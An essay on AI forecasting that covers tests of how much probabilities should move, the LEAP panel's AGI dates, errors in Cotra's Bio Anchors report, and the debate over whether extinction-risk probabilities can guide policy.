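In *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, Kwa calculates how many one-point steps this allows. Each step adds 0.01 squared, or 0.0001, to the movement. Starting from 50%, the expected movement is 0.25, enough for 2,500 steps, or almost five a week over ten years. Starting from 1%, the expected movement is 0.0099, enough for only 99 steps.

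Replies to Kwa show that these averages apply only loosely to any one person. A forecaster at 50% who moves in ten-point steps would need only 25 steps on average. One at 1% who moves in one-point steps has a 50% chance of reaching zero on the first step, and a few very long sequences raise the average to 99. If the only evidence about a catastrophe were the catastrophe itself, a forecaster might go ten years without a weekly change of more than one point. The check works better on a record of many questions, where unusual sequences average out.

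### The panel's AGI dates

In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published its LEAP panel's forecasts of when AGI will arrive. The question counts AGI as having arrived when more than half the panel agrees that a commercially available system outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. Assuming it happens by then, the expert's median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

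These dates are easy to misread as the point at which AGI becomes more likely than not. The expert forecast gives AGI only a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%) and reaches 50% around 2057.

The June report doesn't include the panel's previous forecasts of when AGI will arrive, so the movement test can't yet show whether the current ones are a reasonable revision, but it can show how much change to expect from now on. A forecast of 40% allows a movement of 0.24. If evidence arrives evenly over the 24 years to 2050, the typical change is about ten points a year, so a move from 40% to 50% by June 2027 would not be erratic.

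A year without AGI should by itself lower the panel's probability of AGI by 2050 from 40% to about 39%. If the probability keeps rising instead, either the panel keeps getting surprising news or it is failing to allow for progress it could have predicted. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that every group of experts it reviewed had shortened its estimates in recent years, which fits either explanation.

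The panel's members answered the question about AI's impact by 2040 twice, nine months apart. Of the 264 who answered both times, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level on a ten-level scale and 11% lowered it by more than one, which is only a slight imbalance. Even a large shared rise could have come from one surprise, because they had all seen the same news.

Some individual forecasters have revised their dates in both directions. FutureSearch reports that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them slightly earlier again. Revisions in both directions are some evidence against predictable drift, although a few revisions can't establish much.

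All these tests need probabilities or averages, because a median date can move in a predictable direction even when the forecaster is consistent. Suppose someone gives a 45% chance that AGI arrives in 2035 and a 55% chance that it arrives in 2080. The median is 2080, and it can only stay there or move to 2035. Published dates are usually medians, so a critic should ask for the probability of AGI by a fixed year and track that.

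### What went wrong with Bio Anchors

A forecast for 2050 can fail a test long before then if its inputs are measurable. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report, the most influential AGI forecast of its time, used comparisons such as one with the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AGI. It also estimated when anyone would have that much computation, with a central estimate in the 2050s.

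Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compared Cotra's inputs with what had happened since. Cotra had been close on spending and on the price of computing power. The main error was in algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for the same result. Cotra had assumed about 30% a year, and the later estimate was 200%. Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, Cotra had effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year, while the newer figures gave 10.7-fold. When John Crox put the newer figures into Tom Davidson's updated version of the model, its date for AGI moved to 2030.

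A simplified calculation shows why this input mattered so much. Suppose AGI needs 12 orders of magnitude more effective compute than was available in 2020. The time required is

years = 12/log10(yearly growth)

which gives 21.6 years at 3.6-fold growth and 11.7 years at 10.7-fold. Correcting algorithmic progress alone raises growth to 8.3-fold and cuts the time to 13 years. By contrast, a tenfold error in the computation AGI needs moves the date by less than two years at either rate. Critics had spent much of their effort on the strange biological comparisons, which hardly affected the answer.

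Cotra had acknowledged that algorithmic progress was the least-researched part. The estimate came mainly from one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed had halved every 16 months, so efficiency grew about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra lowered that rate because progress on a transformative system might be slower, but even 1.7-fold would have been far too low.

The report let readers vary its assumptions, but it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those now commonly forecast. Alexander quotes Marius Hobbhahn's explanation that the model used single fixed values for important inputs that should have had ranges. In the simplified calculation, letting algorithmic progress vary between 30% and 200% a year would alone have spread the arrival date over almost nine years.

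*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the fault lay in the method. Multiplying rough guesses works when each is off by a factor of about two, because the errors partly cancel. Five such guesses typically give an answer within a factor of about five. The method fails when one guess is unrelated to the quantity being estimated. One of Cotra's comparisons was the computation done by all animals during evolution, most of it by nematode worms. According to the essay, any weighted average that includes such a number probably doesn't deserve trust.

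Alexander replies to that kind of criticism that keeping only the most plausible comparison barely changes the result. That defends the result better than the method, since extreme guesses won't always cancel. The corrected date of 2030 doesn't prove the model was right either, because AGI had not arrived when Alexander wrote and the date merely agreed with other people's forecasts. The review establishes only that Cotra's date depended on a growth rate that anyone could check within a few years, and that the rate was wrong.

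### Are extinction probabilities too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not use probabilities of extinction from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for extinction from AI.

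- Past frequencies need a reference class, and nothing like extinction from AI has happened.
- A calculation from theory needs a trusted model. Astronomers have one for asteroids, because they can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to large ones, but nobody has one for AI.
- Personal judgement needs a track record, and nobody has one for events like this.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that it's impossible to tell from a record of ordinary forecasts whether someone exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and gives it, and another who also knows it but never forecasts below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts for the better one to reliably get the better log score.

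That number depends heavily on the design. About 1,100 questions would be enough if both answer the same questions, so that luck affects them almost equally, and if all the events have a true probability below 1%, so that every question helps. Larger exaggerations are even easier to detect. If someone gives 1% to 300 independent events that really have a one-in-a-million chance, probably none will happen, and the record will favour, by a factor of 20, a rival who said one in a million.

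Researchers can therefore test whether people exaggerate small risks in general. But the results may not carry over to AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still holds there. Someone who is well calibrated on rare floods and bank failures may still be wrong by a factor of 100 about extinction.

Their argument about legitimacy doesn't depend on scoring. Governments have to justify restrictions to the people who bear the burden, and "a forecaster with a good record said 5%" is a poor justification when others with good records say 0.1%. They reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, and prefer policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

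One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it either, and that a policy should also work well if the risk is high. Alexander makes a similar point about people who conclude from a model's flaws that everything will be fine. A government that calls a risk "negligible" instead of giving a number has still estimated it, only less precisely.

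A compromise is to state a range. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, gives a best estimate of 1.6% for catastrophe from out-of-control AGI but prefers to present a whole distribution, because the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. Suppose a forecaster thinks that a fully informed person would put the risk at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10%, each equally likely. The average is 2.8%, although three of the four values are 1% or less. For a bet or a cost-benefit calculation, the right number is 2.8%. The range also shows that research could easily change the estimate, which is a reason to fund it.

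Ranges also show which decisions depend on the disagreement. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 10,000 units. A safeguard that costs 1 unit and removes a tenth of the risk is worth having if the risk is above 0.1%. In Rosenberg and colleagues' study, the sceptics put the risk at 0.12% and the concerned group put it at 20%, so both should support the safeguard, though the sceptics only narrowly. A halt to development that costs 100 units and removes half the risk is worthwhile only if the risk is above 2%, so the two groups should disagree about it. Governments can adopt the safeguard without settling who is right, but accepting or rejecting the halt implies a view on whether the risk is above 2%.
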